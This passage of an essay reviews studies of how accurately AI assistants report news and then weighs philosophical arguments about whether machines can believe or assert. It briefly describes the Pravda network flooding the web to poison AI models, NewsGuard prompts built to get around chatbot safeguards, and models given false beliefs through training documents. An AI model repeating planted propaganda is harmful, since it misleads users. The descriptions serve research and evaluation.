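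ChatGPT could not have learned what had happened in Caracas by feeling surprised. Surprise might even have strengthened its denial, since people also dismiss reports that seem incredible. Doubt about its own knowledge would have been more useful, if it had led to a search. But a rule to search whenever a question mentions a recent event would have the same effect, and there is no reason to think that Claude and Gemini answered correctly because they felt more doubt.

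The EBU study contains an even clearer case of fact taken for fiction. The NASA astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days, because their spacecraft malfunctioned. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked Gemini in 2025 why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space, Gemini replied that they had not been, and that the user might be thinking of a science fiction film. It gave the Portuguese broadcaster RTP a similar answer without citing any sources, so it may not have looked for any.

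A system can find the right information and still give a wrong answer. When the Dutch broadcaster NOS asked who the pope was in May 2025, Copilot named Francis and then added that he had died on 21 April. It failed to compare two sentences in its own answer. This kind of failure is the strongest argument for an epistemic feeling, because people often sense that something is wrong before they can say what it is. But a model could also catch the contradiction if it were instructed to reread its answer and look for one.

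With images, the missing information is often where they came from. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, found that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had misdated a genuine police video of a crowd at a London rally, saying it showed a protest against lockdowns in 2020. A feeling of familiarity could easily have encouraged that mistake. Checking who posted the video, and when, would have been a better guide.

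### How often assistants get the news wrong

Cases like these cannot show how often assistants fail, because people share striking failures and rarely share ordinary correct answers. Google also said that a very large number of the AI Overview screenshots circulating in 2024 were fake, including ones that appeared to show dangerous advice on smoking in pregnancy. To measure the failure rate, researchers have to choose the questions in advance and grade every answer.

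The EBU study did this on a large scale. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked the free versions of four assistants the same 30 questions, in 14 languages. The questions came from real searches, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and the researchers did not choose them to be difficult. Journalists graded 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had produced them. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of fact from opinion, and whether the assistant had added its own opinions. A problem counted as significant if it could, for example, materially mislead a reader.

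At least one significant problem appeared in 45% of the answers. The most common was sourcing, at 31%, which included claims that the cited page did not support and answers with no links, so the 45% figure is not the share of answers that were false. Significant problems with accuracy, including misquotation, affected 20%. Only 6% had a significant problem separating fact from opinion. The last column of the table leaves out misquotation and is derived from the study's published counts.

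| Assistant | Any significant problem | Sourcing | Factual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall result but the fewest significant factual errors. Its sourcing score may partly reflect the test's design, since each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's reporting where possible. Gemini often credited the broadcaster with phrases like "according to", then linked to something else or to nothing.

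The graders may also have differed in strictness. The share of answers with a significant problem ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, although some of that difference could reflect how well the assistants handle each language. The broadcasters have a stake in the result, because they want AI companies to use news differently.

The BBC had run a similar test six months earlier, so its own results give some idea of the trend. Significant problems of any kind fell from 51% of answers to 37%, and accuracy problems from 31% to 25%. In July 2026 the EBU was still citing the 2025 figures, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). Those figures are for models such as GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced.

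Two newer studies used different methods and reached rather different conclusions. For Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), staff asked leading chatbots 22 questions every day for ten weeks and graded the answers by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the sensitive civic questions. The recurring faults were giving outdated facts and presenting rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

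A startup called Forum AI reported a higher error rate in May 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. It asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news and found at least one factual error in almost 36% of the answers about elections. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model and counted any error, while the broadcasters counted only serious ones, so the higher rate is not evidence that chatbots have become worse.

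### From judging style to checking claims

Before chatbots, many attempts to detect "fake news" by computer judged how an article was written rather than whether its claims were true. Researchers trained a classifier on articles labelled real or fake, and it learned which words and stylistic features went with each label. If the fake articles came from sensational websites and the real ones from news agencies, capital letters and emotional headlines could be enough to get a high score, even on new articles from the same sources. But these features indicate an article's genre, so a classifier that relies on them will accept a false story written in the sober style of a news agency and reject a true one by an excitable writer. It would probably have classified "Jimmy's World" as real.

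Language models can make a similar mistake. Qazinform's *Scientists invent fake illness and AI spreads it as real* cites Mahmud Omar of Harvard Medical School, who says studies have found that models are more likely to elaborate on a false claim when it looks like formal medical writing. This may have helped bixonimania spread. People who read chatbots' answers can be misled in the same way, because Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain hidden errors.

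An assistant with a search engine can do better than a style classifier by comparing a claim with other evidence. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and tracks false stories, has tested how well chatbots do this. For each of ten false claims, it asks a neutral question, a question that assumes the claim is true, and a question that tries to get around the chatbot's safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

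Between August 2024 and August 2025, the share of the chatbots' responses that repeated a false claim rose from 18% to 35%. The total failure rate, which also counts refusals to answer, fell from 49% to 35% only because refusals fell from 31% to zero. NewsGuard connects these changes with web search, which led chatbots to answer questions they would once have declined.

The problem here was the incentive to answer. The chatbots of 2024 probably did not need feelings to decline to answer, because their caution came from their design and disappeared when developers changed it.

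A chatbot that declines to answer can also leave a false claim uncorrected. *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026) reports a NewsGuard test of false claims that favour China. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk the claims 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to discuss topics that Beijing considers sensitive. The claims differed from those used in 2025, so the drop from 35% that year to 24% does not measure improvement.

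The most informative recent test is *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), by the American broadcaster NPR. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false stories that Russia, China or Iran had spread since December and wrote two questions about each. They put the 30 questions to six popular chatbots with web access. An answer counted as a success if it challenged the claim at the start, analysed it accurately and reached the right conclusion. About three-quarters of the answers met this standard.

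All six chatbots rejected the premise of a question about why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery, which Russia had in fact shelled. Asked about a petition in Taiwan, ChatGPT noted that the reported numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media, which is the kind of source information the rock summary lacked. Meta AI did worse with a story that Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally. It attributed the story to the magazine Le Point, which had never published it, and mentioned only in its sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

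The AI summaries above search results debunked fewer false stories than the chatbots did. Google's summaries usually succeeded, while those from Microsoft's Bing mostly failed. Google objected that people rarely ask such questions and that many of the "failed" answers still gave useful context and links.

These successes depend partly on people having already investigated the story, so a chatbot that debunks a rumour after journalists have done so may still repeat one that nobody has checked. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper cited by NPR that AI tools are wrong more often when dubious sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Propagandists can create that situation deliberately. Lawfare describes the Pravda network, about 150 pro-Kremlin sites that publish tens of thousands of articles a week to influence search engines and AI models.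 When NewsGuard tested ten leading chatbots, they repeated the network's false claims a third of the time.

Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that chatbots' answers usually improve when he asks them to look at the evidence and sources again. This is one expert's experience, not a controlled test, but it suggests that some errors come from too little checking and that a user can correct them with one sentence.

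### Whether people would have done better

NPR also compared the chatbots with ordinary search engines. It counted a search engine as failing only if every relevant link on its first page repeated the false story uncritically. This standard is generous, because a user might still click on a link that repeats the story. Even so, the search engines failed more often than the chatbots, though less often than the AI summaries.

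NPR compared tools and did not ask any people to answer the questions. Caulfield said that a teacher would be "ecstatic" if students got three-quarters of such questions right with a search engine, but nobody tested any students. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) found that people learned as much about politics from talking to a chatbot as from searching the web themselves. This suggests that chatbots' errors do not make them worse than search as a way to learn, although it does not show how a person's answers would compare with a chatbot's.

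The broadcasters did not grade any answers by people either. Most adults who followed the news in May 2025 could have named the new pope, but far fewer could have explained how Trump calculated his tariffs. In a fair comparison, members of the public would answer the same 30 questions with a search engine and a few minutes for each, and the journalists would grade their answers mixed in with the assistants'.

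## Philosophical arguments that believing requires feeling

Better searching and stricter grading can reduce a chatbot's false answers. But if belief is partly a feeling, a chatbot without feelings would still believe none of its answers, even the true ones. The best-known argument that belief is partly a feeling comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, and it starts from the difference between fact and fiction.

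### Hume and the centaur

A novelist can describe an invented murder in as much detail as a historian would describe a real one. In his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), Hume asked how believing such a story differs from only imagining it. The difference cannot be in the content of the thought. In Hume's example, one person believes that Julius Caesar died in his bed and another does not, but both are thinking of the same man, bed and death.

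Hume's *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) contains a compact version of the argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Whatever one person believes, another can imagine without believing it.
2. Believing must therefore add something to the thought.
3. If it added another idea, such as the idea of existence, people could believe whatever they liked, because they can combine ideas at will.
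4. People cannot believe whatever they like. Anyone can picture a man's head on a horse's body, but nobody can decide to believe that such an animal ever lived.

Hume concludes that belief differs from fiction in "some sentiment or feeling" that the will cannot produce. He thinks this feeling comes from habit. People who have often seen dry wood burn expect flames as soon as someone throws a log on the fire. They can also imagine the log putting the fire out, but that thought feels different.

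The last step is the weak point, because the argument shows at most that belief adds something other than an idea, and that the will does not control it. A feeling would fit that description, but so would other things. Suppose a delivery robot has one map that it uses to plan routes and another showing streets that the council might build. Its software adds a street to the first map only when its cameras have detected the street, so its owner cannot put one there by asking. The same street can appear on both maps, but only the first map guides the robot's wheels. This arrangement does not require a feeling.

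Language models show a similar contrast. Telling a model to play Darwin barely changed what it represented as true, but training it on false documents often did. This may fit Hume's view that belief comes from repeated experience, although reading documents is very different from watching logs burn. If language models have no feelings, the example suggests that a system can resist believing on request without them.

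### What kind of feeling Hume meant

In the main text of the *Treatise*, Hume said that a belief is just a more vivid idea. He reasoned that two ideas of the same thing can differ only in vividness, much as a shade of red can change only in brightness without becoming a different colour. *Hume's Second Thoughts About Belief* (Jacovides, 2024) argues that poetry changed Hume's mind. A reader's mental picture of Dracula biting Lucy is probably more vivid than their belief that Dover is the capital of Delaware, but only the second is a belief.

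In an Appendix published in 1740, Hume admitted the mistake. He now said that ideas of the same thing can differ in feeling, not only in vividness, and that belief has a feeling of its own. He tried calling it force, solidity, firmness and steadiness, and decided that none of these words was quite right. The Dracula example doesn't refute this version, but the new theory may be trivial. If all anyone can say about the feeling is that beliefs have it, the theory is close to the claim that beliefs are thoughts that people believe. Jacovides considers this objection and notes the possible reply that Hume's wider theory still has content, because it explains how the feeling spreads from what people perceive to what they have learned to associate with it.

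Other scholars, including Louis Loeb and Kaveh Kamooneh, think that words like "steadiness" refer to what a belief does rather than how it feels. A steady idea keeps its influence on thought and action, while a daydream soon loses it. Hume encourages this reading when he says that belief makes ideas the "governing principle of our actions". Jacovides replies that when Hume explained his own mistake, he distinguished between feelings rather than contrasting a feeling with a disposition. Jacovides seems right about what Hume meant, but the steadiness reading may be the better theory of belief. It would allow an unfeeling machine to believe something if the right information had a stable enough influence on what the machine did.

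One of Hume's examples makes the feeling hard to deny. Two people had an experience together, and one of them has forgotten it. She understands her friend's description of it but remembers nothing. Then it comes back to her. She is still thinking of the same event, but it now feels different, and she believes that it happened. At the same moment, she also becomes willing to vouch for the story, rely on it in later decisions and correct her friend's version. The example shows that a feeling can arrive together with a belief, but not which of these changes makes her thought a belief.

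### Belief as a kind of emotion

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist and philosopher William James describes belief, or the sense of reality, as a feeling more like the emotions than like anything else. He thinks the opposite of belief is doubt, not disbelief, because someone who disbelieves a claim has already settled the question by believing something that contradicts it. He also mentions people who inhale nitrous oxide, or laughing gas, and feel overwhelming conviction without being able to say what they are convinced of. This is good evidence that a feeling of conviction exists, but it also suggests that the feeling is not enough for belief, since a belief has to be about something.

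Much of what James says about telling the real from the unreal does not depend on emotion. He imagines a newborn mind whose only experience is a hallucinated candle. The mind would accept the candle as real because it knows nothing that contradicts it. Similarly, a man can dream of a winged horse without difficulty until he says that the horse is his old mare Maggie, standing in her stall. Then the wings conflict with what he knows about Maggie, and he has to give up either the wings or that knowledge.

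Stories avoid such conflicts because each has its own world. James lists the worlds of the *Iliad*, *King Lear* and *The Pickwick Papers* alongside those of the senses and of science, and says that things can be definitely true within each. A system needs to distinguish these worlds to handle Sherlock Holmes's address. A machine could do this by tracking which claims belong together and which contradict each other.

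Emotion plays a part when someone has to choose one of these worlds as the real one. According to James, a thing counts as real for us only if it is interesting and important, and reality in this sense means "relation to our emotional and active life". But many readers find Mr Pickwick more interesting than sulphuric acid without believing in him, and the acid will burn them whether or not it interests them. A thing's relation to our active life therefore seems to matter more than its relation to our emotions in making it count as real.

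The philosopher Miriam Schleifer McCormick goes further than James. In *Belief as emotion* (2025), she argues that belief is an emotion, and that emotions are inseparable blends of feeling and representation. Just as someone who is afraid feels that there is danger, someone who believes something feels that they are representing the world accurately. In an essay, *The divide between belief and emotion is an illusion*, she says this helps explain why people keep acting on biases they know they have, and why some hold religious beliefs without living by them. She also rejects the idea that a perfect believer would be a flawless information processor, an ideal she associates with the AI industry.

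In *Belief as emotion*, a commentary on her book, McGrath (2025) doubts that these cases are as hard as she thinks for the standard view of beliefs as states that respond to evidence. He also doubts that belief is an emotion.

Using human examples to settle what machines can do raises a further problem. In people, the feeling that something is accurate normally accompanies the ability to check it, reason from it and act on it. Biases and half-hearted faith show that the feeling and these abilities can be separated to some extent, but the people concerned still have feelings. To show that an unfeeling system could not believe, McCormick would need an argument that these abilities alone are not enough for belief.

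### Beliefs that nobody is feeling

If belief is a feeling, it is unclear how anyone can have thousands of beliefs at once. Most people believe that Paris is in France even when they are asleep or thinking about something else, and probably feel nothing about it at those times.

In *Belief*, the Australian doctor Leicester (2020) defends Hume against this objection. He thinks belief is a weak feeling that people often fail to notice, and that long-lasting beliefs are stored as memories until something brings them to mind. A person asked about Paris retrieves the memory, and the feeling comes with it.

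This reply is sensible but concedes a lot, because it counts a stored memory as a belief even while nobody feels anything. The memory must therefore qualify through its tendency to produce certain effects later. A feeling may be one of those effects, but so are saying "France" and buying the right train ticket. A driver who stops at a red light while thinking about dinner shows her belief about red lights without any obvious feeling. Leicester could say that she had the feeling without noticing it, but an unnoticed feeling is hard to distinguish from a brain signal that has the same effects without being a feeling.

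Leicester's best argument for a feeling of belief concerns self-knowledge. In a 2008 brain-imaging study, people read statements and pressed a button to show whether they believed them, disbelieved them or were unsure, taking less than four seconds on average. Leicester asks how people could find out so quickly what they believe if believing were only a disposition to behave in certain ways. They do not have to watch themselves behave first, and introspection suggests that they feel it.

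People clearly need some quick internal signal, but the argument does not show that the signal must be a feeling. Researchers can use truth probes to read a signal of roughly this kind from a language model without observing its behavior. Whether models can use such a signal to report their own beliefs is a separate question. Jacovides similarly argues that most of the explanatory power of Hume's system comes from the links it describes, between experience and expectation or between belief and joy or grief, and that those links could stay the same whatever belief consists of.

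The feeling theory also gives little support to the claim that machines make mistakes because they lack emotion. Leicester thinks the feeling evolved to let animals act quickly on limited information, not to indicate truth, and that one of its main effects is to stop people from looking further. He cites a 1977 experiment in which a quarter of the answers that college students felt certain about were wrong. Repetition can also produce the feeling, which is why slogans work. A machine without the feeling would lack something that often makes people stop checking too soon.

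### Pity for people who never existed

Emotions about fiction, such as readers' pity for Tolstoy's Anna Karenina, cause a different problem. The philosophers Colin Radford and Kendall Walton made this puzzle famous in the 1970s. Three claims all seem true, but they cannot all be:

- Readers pity Anna Karenina.
- Nobody can pity someone without believing that she really suffered.
- Readers do not believe that Anna Karenina really suffered.

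Radford accepted that readers' pity for fictional characters is real and concluded that it is somehow incoherent. Walton denied that readers literally pity the characters. In his view, readers are playing a game of make-believe, and their tears and tight throats are part of it. Others deny that pity requires believing the suffering is real, because vividly imagining someone's suffering seems to be enough.

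If the pity for Anna is real, a reader who went by strength of feeling would believe in her before believing in the contents of a land registry. Emotion also fails as a test on Walton's account, which separates real pity from make-believe pity largely by whether the person believes in the suffering. The reader would already need to know whether the story was true to tell which kind of pity it was.

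According to Jacovides, Hume's own eventual reply was that the same passion feels different when a poem causes it, so a feeling that would be unpleasant in life can be enjoyable in a tragedy. Hume partly agreed with the French writer Fontenelle, who thought that knowing a scene is fictional takes away some of its pain. But in Fontenelle's explanation the knowledge comes first and softens the feeling, so the softer feeling cannot be how the audience found out that the scene was fictional.

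Enjoyment is an unreliable sign that an audience takes a story to be fiction. Hume himself discussed Cicero's speech against Verres, a corrupt Roman governor, which describes unjust executions. The audience takes the executions to be real, so the horror is not "softened by fiction", yet the speech moves them and gives pleasure. A defender of Hume can reply that belief has its own feeling, different from pity, fear or enjoyment. That reply is consistent, but it concedes that someone could lack all the ordinary emotions and still have the one feeling that matters for telling fact from fiction.

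### Theories that allow an unfeeling believer

Many philosophers define belief without mentioning feeling. Schwitzgebel (2000), in *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, says that most philosophers of mind think believing something, such as that there is beer in the fridge, involves having a representation of it.

| Theory | To believe that there is beer in the fridge is to... | Can something that feels nothing believe it? |
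|---|---|---|
| Feeling | have the thought with a feeling of belief, or a memory that brings the feeling back | No |
| Emotion | feel that one is representing the fridge accurately | No |
| Representational | have an internal representation of the beer with the right effects on reasoning and action | Yes |
| Dispositional | tend to act, speak and reason as if the beer were there | Yes |
| Interpretationist | behave in a way that makes most sense if one believes it | Yes |
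| Phenomenal dispositional | tend to act and reason that way, and also to feel surprise if the beer is gone | Only as a borderline case |

*AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) applies most of these theories to language agents, which combine a language model with files recording the system's observations and goals. A 2023 experiment placed such agents in a simulated town called Smallville. One agent, whose goal was to hold a Valentine's Day party, invited the other residents, asked what they would like to do there and changed its plans accordingly.

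On a dispositional theory, this agent is a believer because it acts in ways that would achieve its goals if its beliefs were true. An interpretationist would say its many conversations are hard to make sense of without mentioning the party. A representationalist can point to the sentences in its memory files, which have meanings and affect what it does. A language model on its own may have no such files, so a representationalist would have to look for representations in its activations, where the evidence is less direct.

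These theories might seem to imply that even a thermostat believes the room is cold. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a reply from interpretationists such as Daniel Dennett, who say that talk of beliefs is justified only when it explains a system better than describing it as a physical object or a piece of equipment does. A thermostat fails this test because we can explain it without mentioning beliefs. Other theories set stricter conditions for belief that don't involve feeling. Psychofunctionalists think that a state is a belief only if it plays the role that psychology discovers beliefs to play in people, and a language agent may be built too differently from people to have such states.

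Schwitzgebel describes each belief as a cluster of tendencies to act, to draw conclusions, and to have experiences such as surprise. Feelings are part of the cluster, but no single feeling or other tendency is necessary, and a person can have a good excuse for lacking some of them. Joe, for example, may believe that there is beer in his fridge but never mention it because he is stingy. When a person has only part of the cluster and no good excuse for lacking the rest, there may be no correct yes-or-no answer about whether she holds the belief. For example, Geraldine sincerely denies that her teenage son smokes marijuana but becomes suspicious whenever he comes home late with bloodshot eyes.

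The language model that used a false law of gravity but marked it as a mistake in someone else's text looks a bit like Geraldine. On Schwitzgebel's account, once researchers have described how the model behaves in each situation, there may be nothing more to discover about what it "really" believes. If the model feels nothing, it also lacks a group of tendencies that human believers have. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini infer that, on this account, an unfeeling system could be at most a borderline believer, however well it acted and reasoned.

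Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are not convinced that feelings belong in the cluster. Schwitzgebel uses them partly to deal with imaginary creatures such as Galen Strawson's "weather watchers", who have beliefs about the weather but cannot act on them, so something inside them must make them believers. But that could be their tendency to draw conclusions, without any feelings. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest that if intelligent aliens arrived, people could know that the aliens had beliefs before finding out whether they were conscious. This seems plausible, but someone who already thinks that belief requires feeling would reply that people were making a reasonable guess.

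### Machines that do not give a damn

Some critics focus more on what a believer has at stake than on the feeling of belief. The American philosopher John Haugeland complained that computers "don't give a damn". *The Prospects for AI*, a set of Lancaster University course notes, explains his reasoning. A computer has no sense of self that shame or embarrassment could damage, and some stories make sense only to someone who knows what that is like. For example, someone translating a story about an embarrassing event into German has to understand why the event was embarrassing.

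A machine could pass this test. Language models now translate jokes and awkward anecdotes fluently, presumably without ever having felt awkward themselves. Defenders of Haugeland can reply that the models are reproducing what they learned from millions of people who did care. *Haugeland's understanding* (2025) develops this kind of view, drawing on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger. It argues that caring about the world and being able to take responsibility are conditions for understanding anything, and it criticises "additive" theories, which treat understanding as something that can be built up part by part. If that is right, a perfect translation would not be evidence of understanding, and a machine that lacked understanding could still translate without mistakes.

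Others think that machines could be made to care. An essay in Epoché Magazine (2023), inspired by Heidegger and Haugeland, suggests that this might happen if AI became more responsive to limits such as time and finitude. The neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio have proposed machines that work to survive by keeping their internal condition within the range in which they can function. Events would then be good or bad for the machine itself, not only for its owner.

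Robots already do something like this in a small way. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes iCub robots with battery sensors that become more cautious as their power runs down. This behaviour developed because an empty battery would stop the robots from finishing their tasks, and nobody labelled it as anxiety during programming. Li and colleagues say that an artificial emotion, as they define it, need not involve any human-like feeling.

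Such stakes could make a robot more accurate about its battery, since a robot that overestimates its charge will run out of power and can learn from that. But its survival does not depend on whether Sherlock Holmes really lived on Baker Street, so the need to keep its battery charged gives it no reason to get that question right. A training penalty for wrong answers could give a machine such a reason, even if it had no body.

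Having something to lose can also make believers less accurate. Leicester notes that people tend to believe what they wish were true and to take credit for successes, which protects their self-esteem. A machine that cared about its own survival might be tempted to believe that its battery was fine. Emotional behaviour can also slow a machine down. In one experiment described by Li and colleagues, users found a robot more likeable when it apologised and reacted emotionally during an assembly task, but it took much longer to finish.

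### The seven fault lines

In *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) combine several of these complaints into one argument. They divide human judgment into seven stages, compare each with what a language model does, and find a "fault line" at every stage. They conclude that language models do not form beliefs. Most of the fault lines mix testable claims with claims about what judgment is.

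| Fault line | Claim that an experiment could refute | Claim about what judgment is |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | Models miss sarcasm and threats in written conversations | Judgment must start from perceiving a world, not from text |
| Parsing | Cutting words into pieces makes models misread them | Dividing up a string is not grasping a situation |
| Experience | Models treat physically impossible events as plausible | Statistical patterns are not real concepts |
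| Motivation | Training creates no internal states that resemble preferences | A system without aims of its own cannot care about truth |
| Causality | Models fail when familiar correlations no longer help | Combining pieces of text is not reasoning |
| Metacognition | Models cannot track their own reliability or withhold an answer | "I'm not sure" is only a string of words |
| Value | Contradictions have no effect inside a model | A prediction is not a commitment |

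Some of the claims in the middle column are too strong. The paper says that language models lack metacognition entirely, but some models abstain mainly on questions they would have got wrong. The activations of larger models also distinguish impossible events from improbable ones. Quattrociocchi and colleagues acknowledge that newer models detect sarcasm better, but describe the improvement as fragile.

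They cite studies in which models did much worse when asked about unfamiliar causal relationships. That is a real weakness, but it does not prove that a system cannot reason, because people also do worse on unfamiliar problems. In a well-known puzzle that Leicester describes, people see four cards showing T, e, 4 and 7, and have to decide which ones to turn over to check that every card with a consonant on one side has an even number on the other. Most choose T alone, or T and 4, when they need T and 7. They do much better when the same puzzle is about checking the ages of people drinking beer in a bar.

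Models "must always produce an output" only in the sense that they must choose a next token. They don't have to make a judgment, because the tokens can spell out "I don't know". Quattrociocchi and colleagues would answer that these words do not reflect any internal signal of confidence. But if a model produces them more often when its answer would be wrong, something inside it must be tracking, at least roughly, whether it is likely to be right.

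Their central argument is that nothing in the way models generate text separates true continuations from false ones. They describe text generation as a random walk over a network of words, in which the model picks each next word at random according to its probabilities. In their view, this procedure distinguishes continuations only by how likely they are.

This accurately describes the sampling step, but not how the model calculates the probabilities, which is where any knowledge would be. A chess program could also be described as choosing its next move from a list of probabilities, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the program contained no representation of the board. Results from truth probes, though limited to fairly simple statements, contradict the claim that models register only likelihood.

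The claims in the right-hand column are harder to test, and the paper's main conclusion depends on them. Quattrociocchi and colleagues use "Epistemia" for a condition in which plausible language replaces judgment, so that users feel they know something without having evaluated it. They recommend testing how models handle uncertainty, whether their conclusions change when causes change, and whether they abstain when they should. But they also say that Epistemia persists even when a model's answers are accurate and well calibrated, so it is unclear what a model would gain by passing the tests, apart from being more useful. Because the condition is present whether an answer is right or wrong, it cannot explain why some answers are wrong.

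Their warning to users is reasonable whether or not machines have beliefs. People sometimes accept a fluent answer from a chatbot without checking it, but they do the same with confident friends, who do have feelings about what they are saying.

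## Philosophical arguments about whether a machine can assert anything

Whether a chatbot can assert anything is a separate question from whether it has beliefs, and from whether belief needs feeling. A man who tells the police he was home all evening, knowing he was out, asserts something he does not believe, so assertion does not require believing what one says. It does require more than giving accurate information, since a thermometer does that and nobody thinks it asserts anything.

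Some philosophers think chatbots cannot assert anything, partly because a chatbot loses nothing when it is wrong. On this view, a chatbot's answer about Sherlock Holmes's address is more like a thermometer reading than a tour guide's statement, even when it is right.

### Bernard Williams's machine

In "Deciding to Believe", an essay in his 1973 book *Problems of the Self*, the English philosopher Bernard Williams describes a machine that makes assertions. But he says the word "assertion" needs heavy scare quotes here, because our concept of it depends on "deciding to say something which does or does not mirror what you believe". Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains Williams's reasoning that a speaker can assert something sincerely only if she could have chosen to be insincere, and that this choice requires will, which a machine lacks.

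A weather station that prints whatever its sensors record fits this description. If the printout is wrong, something has broken, because the station cannot record rain and deliberately print "sunshine".

Language models differ in that their output can conflict with what they represent as true, at least on short and simple statements. When researchers tell a model to play Charles Darwin, for example, it produces sentences that its activations usually still class as false. It is less clear whether the model decides to say something it represents as false. People can lie on instruction, as a receptionist does when her boss tells her to say he is out and she knows he is in. A critic who argues that the decision belonged to the person who wrote the instruction therefore has to explain what deciding involves beyond an internal process that selects one sentence over another to suit a goal. In Mallory's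 version of the argument, machines lack will, and feeling plays no part.

### What the main accounts require

On one traditional account, asserting something means expressing a belief. Liars assert things they do not believe, so most defenders of this account require only that the speaker be capable of believing or disbelieving what she says. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, add that she probably needs intentions as well. Ants that happened to trace "N'Djamena is the capital of Chad" in the sand would not be asserting it. The philosopher Paul Grice required the speaker to have three intentions: that the hearer believe something, that the hearer recognise this aim, and that the hearer believe it partly because of that recognition.

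A chatbot would need some understanding of other minds to meet Grice's standard. Williams and Bayne cite tests in which models reasoned unreliably about people's mental states, though those models are now old. They also doubt that ordinary speakers usually reason so elaborately about other minds, and children under three may be unable to.

A second group of philosophers define assertion by a rule, much as the rules of chess define a legal move. They disagree about whether the rule is to say only what you know, what you believe, what you have good reason to believe, or what is true. In *Assertion is Weak*, Mandelkern and Dorst (2022) argue that the basic rule is to say what you believe, and that believing something takes only a fairly low degree of confidence.

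A statement can break the knowledge rule, which says that one should assert only what one knows, and still be an assertion. Someone who guesses a colleague's birthday and states it flatly has broken the rule but has still asserted a date. A chatbot that guesses on half the questions it cannot answer might likewise be asserting badly. It is harder to explain what makes a machine subject to the rule at all. A cat that knocks a pawn forward two squares has not opened a game of chess. Some philosophers say that a speaker has to understand or accept the rule, and others say that hearers have to be able to penalise the speaker for breaking it.

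On the third account, to assert something is to take on a commitment. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr stresses that the speaker makes this commitment to particular people. A woman who tells her neighbour that the bank opens on Sundays is answerable to him, not to the whole town, for the claim being true and for having a reason to make it. He may ask for her reason, and she should take the claim back if the bank turns out to be closed. Williams and Bayne observe that advanced chatbots defend, explain and retract their claims impressively often, though far from perfectly. Copilot fell short when it named Francis as the pope and then gave the date of his death.

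But behaving like a committed speaker may not be enough to make someone committed. A commitment also entitles other people to hold the speaker to it, and it is unclear what it would mean to hold a chatbot to its word.

### Whether a speaker must have something to lose

Butlin and Viebahn (2025), in *AI assertion*, argue that something can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and the agents it deals with can sanction it. A model that has only learned to predict text does not meet the first requirement, because its outputs function only as likely text. Further training for correctness may give a model's outputs this descriptive function, but Butlin and Viebahn think that other agents still cannot sanction the model.

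Butlin and Viebahn's reason, as Williams and Bayne report it, is that a sanction has to be bad for whoever receives it. People can keep track of how reliable a chatbot is, and training on people's ratings may make a model sensitive to its credibility. Butlin and Viebahn compare such a model to a thermometer that has a button for reporting wrong readings and that cleans and recalibrates itself after enough complaints. Its makers have built in a response to lost credibility, but it has no interests that the loss could harm, so in their view it asserts nothing. To have interests, they suggest, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about something in itself or its surroundings.

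A stronger argument, which brings in emotion, has three premises. A commitment binds a speaker only if breaking it can leave her worse off, nothing leaves her worse off unless she minds it, and minding is a feeling such as shame or the pain of loss. If so, something that feels nothing can never give its word. Butlin and Viebahn stop short of this conclusion because they leave open the possibility that a system could care about something without being conscious.

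Companies are a problem for the stronger argument. When a drug company prints on a packet that its tablets contain no lactose, it makes a claim that a customer who falls ill can hold it to, even though the company feels nothing. The chemist who tested the tablets may have retired, and the employee who typed the label may have been thinking about something else. Similarly, a ministry's press officer who privately doubts the unemployment figures, and does not much care about them, still commits the ministry to them when she reads them out.

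A defender can correctly reply that a company consists of people, and that any penalty eventually reaches some of them, such as managers who lose their jobs or shareholders who lose money. But this reply changes the requirement, because the speaker no longer has to be the one who feels the loss. A shareholder who has never heard of the tablets did not tell anyone that they were free of lactose. If the requirement is only that somebody behind the speaker has feelings, chatbots meet it too, since people own and run the companies that make them.

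Several philosophers treat a chatbot's words as someone else's. According to Williams and Bayne, Philip Nickel compares the machine to an eight-year-old whose father sends her to buy flour, so the request she speaks is his. The comparison works reasonably well for a police department that issues traffic fines through an AI system and endorses whatever it produces. It works less well for a general chatbot, because nobody at the company has seen the answer or agreed to vouch for it.

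Löhr makes the same point with an imagined future version of Amazon's assistant Alexa that keeps learning in its owner's home. If the owner orders chocolate and receives socks, Amazon has to correct the mistake. But if Alexa wrongly reports that the sun is shining, Löhr thinks Amazon owes the owner nothing for that particular statement, because it promised a product that learns from its mistakes and Alexa is working as promised. He calls this a "speech act responsibility gap". He argues that we must either widen our notion of responsibility to include the chatbot or admit that we have no words for what it is doing, and he prefers the first option.

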